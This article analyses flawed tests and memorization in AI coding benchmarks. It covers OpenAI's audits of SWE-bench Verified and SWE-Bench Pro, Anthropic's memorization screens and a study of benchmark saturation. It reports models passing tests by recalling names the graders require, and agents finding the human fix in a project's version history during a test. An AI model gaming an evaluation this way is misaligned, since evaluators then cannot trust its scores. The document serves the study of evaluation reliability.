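This ceiling is only an estimate. OpenAI called the flawed tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", so a model might still pass some of them. OpenAI also didn't review the other 362 tasks, whose tests could be too lenient. Prathifkumar and colleagues cite a finding that SWE-bench scores fall by 4.5% when evaluators run all of a project's tests instead of only those in the files that the pull request changed. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, but it earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, which would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%.

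The faults had remained after OpenAI's original screening, in which three developers checked each task. A reviewer who sees both the issue and the human fix may easily miss that the issue leaves out a detail the tests require.

OpenAI also looked for memorized tasks. It had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 knew the answers and had 15 turns to try different ways of getting a model to reveal what it remembered. Another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away itself. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks or fixes, but OpenAI's examples are not equally convincing:

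- Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier of the Django username task. It described the issue and gave the corrected code with the right file and line numbers. This is the clearest case, because the prompt contained nothing from which to work out the answer.
- GPT-5.2 received part of an issue about a login function that queries the database even when the username is missing. It reproduced the exact fix, including a check for a missing password that the prompt hadn't mentioned.
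- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines from Astropy, an astronomy library, together with the comment above them. But the fix consisted of deleting those lines, so they had been in the public code beforehand, and the prompt had already described the change. The model clearly remembered Astropy's code, but it may never have seen the fix.

The examples show that models from all three companies had memorized some of the 500 tasks, but OpenAI doesn't report how many each model could recall.

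### How memory helps a model pass an unfair test

Memory is especially useful when a test requires something that the issue doesn't mention. In one Django task, the hidden tests use a new parameter called edit_only. The issue doesn't explicitly specify this parameter, so a programmer could solve the problem well but fail the tests by choosing a different name.

In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 produced the parameter name edit_only from memory, placed its addition to Django around version 4.1 or 4.2, and predicted that the hidden tests would check the new behavior. Django did introduce the parameter in version 4.1.

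Knowing a later version of Django was enough, even if the model had never seen the issue or the patch. Removing SWE-bench tasks from the training data would not prevent this, because the same name appears in Django's release notes. A human programmer who knows current Django would have the same advantage. This knowledge is useful in ordinary work, but here it mainly helps the model match what the grader checks for. A model trained on older data could write an equally good fix and fail because it didn't know the name.

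GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. These tasks account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months. OpenAI describes only the edit_only case in detail, so memory may not explain all 31. But flawed tests and memorization made each other worse, because the tests favored models that knew details the tasks didn't state.

OpenAI concluded that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It stopped reporting those scores and advised other developers to use SWE-Bench Pro.

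### Scores above the ceiling

Models soon scored well above 84%. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. A June table by R&D World (2026) lists 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5.

At 95.5%, a model fails 22.5 of the 500 tasks on average. Even if all its failures were among the 82 flawed tasks, it would have to pass

$$82-22.5=59.5$$

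of them, or about 73%. There are several possible explanations.

More thorough work could explain some of it. The extra problems in the SymPy task are all in the same function, so a careful model might find and fix them without being asked. But even if Claude Mythos 5 passed all 26 tasks with wide tests and all 7 with other faults, it must also have passed at least 26 of the 49 tasks with narrow tests.

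Some names are also easier to guess than they look. The pylint tests import get_annotation from a file that also contains a function called get_visibility. A model that follows the project's naming style could choose the right name without having seen it, and a stronger model would probably do this more often.

OpenAI's reviewers may also have been too strict. If Epoch AI's lower error rate is more accurate, 95.5% is only just above the range of possible ceilings.

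When a model passes a test that requires an arbitrary name, the simplest explanation is that it has memorized the name, and GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that this happens. Memorization probably accounts for part of the high scores, but nobody has measured how much. Two models that solve every sound task could differ by seven points or more because one has memorized more of the names that the flawed tests require. A small lead near the top of SWE-bench Verified is therefore poor evidence that one model is the better programmer.

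### Anthropic's memorization screens

Anthropic's reply is that the scores still distinguish between models once the suspect tasks are removed. It had already filtered its training data, but it still saw signs of memorization on SWE-bench Verified, on SWE-Bench Pro, and on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages. In April 2026 it described a screen for memorized solutions:

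1. A Claude model compares each patch with the human fix and estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that the patch came from memory. It looks for copied code where other solutions would have worked, and for distinctive comments. It is told to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce.
2. A separate rule flags patches whose comments largely match those in the human fix.
3. If either check flags any attempt by any of the models, Anthropic removes the task for all of them.
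4. Anthropic scores the models again on the remaining tasks, and repeats this for the full range of probability thresholds.

The scores before screening were:

| Benchmark | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the screen removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead narrowed by at most 3.5 points. The model therefore still led by at least 9.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and almost 21 on SWE-Bench Pro. Anthropic concludes that memorization doesn't explain the improvement, and adds that the model did better on private internal benchmarks too.

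This is good evidence that most of the improvement over Opus 4.6 didn't come from copying human fixes. The result doesn't depend on one choice of threshold, and the comparison is fair because each flagged task was removed for every model. Mythos Preview might also have passed one of the flagged tasks without remembering anything, since it worked out and tested its own solution before ending with the exact helper functions from the human fix.

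However, the screen can miss memory that leaves little trace in the code. For example, a patch might use the name edit_only but otherwise look nothing like the human fix. The screen also doesn't remove tasks with faulty tests. As Anthropic relaxed the screen and put suspect tasks back, the older models' scores fell, while Mythos Preview's stayed about level. Anthropic says this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder tasks.

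The screen covered only Anthropic's own models, so it can't show whether memorization affected their lead over other companies' models. According to *How good is Mythos?*, an outside analysis, Mythos Preview was roughly three months ahead of the trend on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with a month or two on many other high-quality benchmarks. Memorization could explain the difference, but so could training that focused on software.

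Later documents give less detail. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7, also in April 2026, it stated in a footnote that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 held after excluding every task that showed signs of memorization, but it gave no rescored results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, no longer lists SWE-bench Verified. It reports 81.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, and its section on the SWE-bench tests doesn't describe a memorization screen.

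For CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers, Anthropic used a check that doesn't require guessing which answers came from memory. Most of the benchmark's questions and answers were in Anthropic's training data. Anthropic changed 100 items so that they had different answers but about the same difficulty, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview and two competing models scored higher on the changed items than on the originals, so memorized answers probably added little. This check would be much harder for SWE-bench, because each changed task would need a new bug, a new fix and new tests.

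### SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro, made by the company Scale AI, requires larger changes than SWE-bench Verified, often across several files. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, according to *How Code is Evaluated in Benchmarks*, and some of the tasks are private. Developers usually report scores on the 731 public tasks.

In February 2026, OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of memorization in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete human fix word for word. But the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July OpenAI audited this benchmark too.

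OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how the company looked for broken tasks. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In the first review, AI agents ran the tests and studied the code several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task and formed their own opinions before looking at the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

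It sorted the faults into four groups: tests that reject correct solutions over details the instructions don't mention, instructions that leave out things the tests require, misleading instructions, and tests that check so little that an incomplete solution can pass.

The first three kinds of fault lower scores, while the fourth raises them. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. This leaves about 180 broken tasks that should mostly cause good solutions to fail, and so a ceiling of about

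$$1-\frac{180}{731}\approx75\%$$

The same calculation with the other review's figures gives about 77%. The best reported score was a few points above both estimates, as it was on SWE-bench Verified. Again, the cause could be memory, good guesses about unstated requirements, or tasks that the reviewers wrongly judged broken.

OpenAI dropped SWE-Bench Pro because of these faults, and it reported no new evidence of leaks. Keeping every SWE-Bench Pro task out of training data would not have fixed the broken tests.

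OpenAI had some interest in the outcome, since its models scored well below Anthropic's on this benchmark. R&D World lists 58.6% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Mythos 5. But *How Code is Evaluated in Benchmarks* reports that an independent audit in May found errors in 32% of the benchmark's graders, which is close to OpenAI's figure. Faulty tests also don't show that the gap between the two models was an illusion, because both were run on the same tests.

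Some agents have also found the human fix in a project's version history during a test, which changed the rankings on a benchmark run by the company Superconductor. Evaluators such as Epoch AI now delete the later history before testing.

### Would private tests help?

OpenAI now recommends benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. It had already advised benchmark publishers to protect the files with a password and to include a "canary string", unique text that lets AI developers find the files in their training data and remove them. Neither measure would have kept SWE-bench's fixes out of training data, because the fixes were on GitHub before the benchmark existed.

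A private test lets a developer train on all the public examples and still get a meaningful score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 gives an example with ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Anthropic first reported that it had trained the model on only the public training puzzles, but it had also trained on the public test puzzles, so the public test score was no longer useful. The organization behind the benchmark also had semi-private puzzles that Anthropic had not trained on, and Anthropic could report the model's score on those instead.

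A study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning questions how much private tests help. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text-based benchmarks for saturation, which they define as the point where a test can no longer reliably tell the best models apart. They compare the highest score, $s_1$, with the fifth highest, $s_5$, on a test of n questions:

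$$R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)}{\sqrt n}+\dfrac{s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt n}}},\qquad S=e^{-R^2}$$

R is the gap between the two scores divided by an estimate of its uncertainty. S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, and close to 0 when the gap is large. If the top five models on a 500-question test score between 90% and 93%, R is about 0.36 and S is about 0.88, which counts as high saturation.

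By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, and private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that test makers shouldn't rely on secrecy alone to keep a benchmark useful.

Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the comparison between private and public benchmarks is very weak. About half of the 60 were saturated. If private benchmarks saturated only half as often as public ones, we would expect one of the four to be saturated instead of two, and chance could easily hide that difference. The study compares benchmarks at one point in time, so it also doesn't directly measure how fast any of them became saturated.

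Saturation is also a different problem from contamination. Once the best models have all learned to do a task, they will score about the same on a private test of it, even if no question has leaked. A private test that keeps its answers out of training is still valuable, because readers can trust that a high score reflects ability.

The formula affects which benchmarks count as saturated. It uses $\sqrt n$ where the usual standard error has n, so it treats 500 questions as if they were about 22. Akhtar and colleagues chose this to keep a few very large tests from dominating the results. With the usual formula, S in the example falls from 0.88 to about 0.06, which counts as low. When they applied the usual formula to all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same saturation category, although the ranking changed little.

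The study's most consistent finding was that older and smaller tests tend to be more saturated. The effect of age is modest, with 43% of benchmarks less than two years old saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. Tests written by experts also seemed to last longer than others of the same age. Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests, regular replacement of questions, and rules set in advance for when to retire a benchmark.

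Writing new tasks doesn't prevent faulty tests either. The 113 tasks in DeepSWE were written from scratch to avoid contamination. But when Anthropic read through Claude Fable 5.1's failures, it found solutions that had failed the hidden tests even though they were as good as the reference solution, or more careful. Some rejected invalid input that the reference solution accepted.

In FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, project maintainers write the tasks, and the grade depends on code quality as well as hidden tests. This is closer to how programmers judge a patch, but it adds rules that people can dispute. For example, a patch fails if it changes any file outside the task's scope, even if the change is correct and helpful. Fable 5.1 made more of these changes when it worked longer, so its score went down.

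AI agents can make it easier to check for such faults. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that inspects each task for problems such as unstated requirements and missing software. In OpenAI's second audit, the engineers agreed with the agents' fault categories in 74% of cases and marked more tasks as broken than the agents did. Agents therefore seem useful for finding suspect tasks, but not yet reliable enough to replace human reviewers.

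### An audit trail for every score

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that leaderboards be published only with an audit trail. Each score would come with the results of any review of the tasks, the hidden details the tests require, the steps taken against leaks, and the remaining uncertainty. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, the trail would include a second score on those tasks alone.

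Ganhotra notes that OpenAI published the overall findings of its audits but not its verdict on each task, so other evaluators can't remove the broken tasks and recalculate their scores. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 404 of the 500 tasks and Mythos Preview about 470. Without the 82 flawed tasks, Opus 4.6 could have scored anywhere from 77% to 97% on the remaining 418, depending on how many flawed ones it had passed. Mythos Preview could have scored anywhere from 93% to 100%. In principle, the two models could be almost level or more than 20 points apart. Anthropic's screen doesn't settle how far apart they are, because it removed tasks that models seemed to remember, not the ones that OpenAI found faulty.

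Ganhotra wants the same disclosures for companies' internal benchmarks. On its launch page for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports a score of 73.1% on a private benchmark called Expert-SWE, but it gives no scores for other companies' models and doesn't explain how it chose or checked the tasks. Private tasks may be safe from leaks, but readers can't tell whether the tests are fair. An outside auditor could examine the tests without making them public.

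The companies already disclose some problems. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI added a note to GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Such a note doesn't help readers much, because it doesn't show how far the score would fall without the suspect tasks.

If the hidden requirements are published, future models may train on them. A list showing that one Django task requires a parameter called edit_only would reveal that name to any model trained on it. Evaluators could avoid giving some models an advantage by adding such names to the task instructions, so that every model receives them whether or not its training data included Django's release notes.
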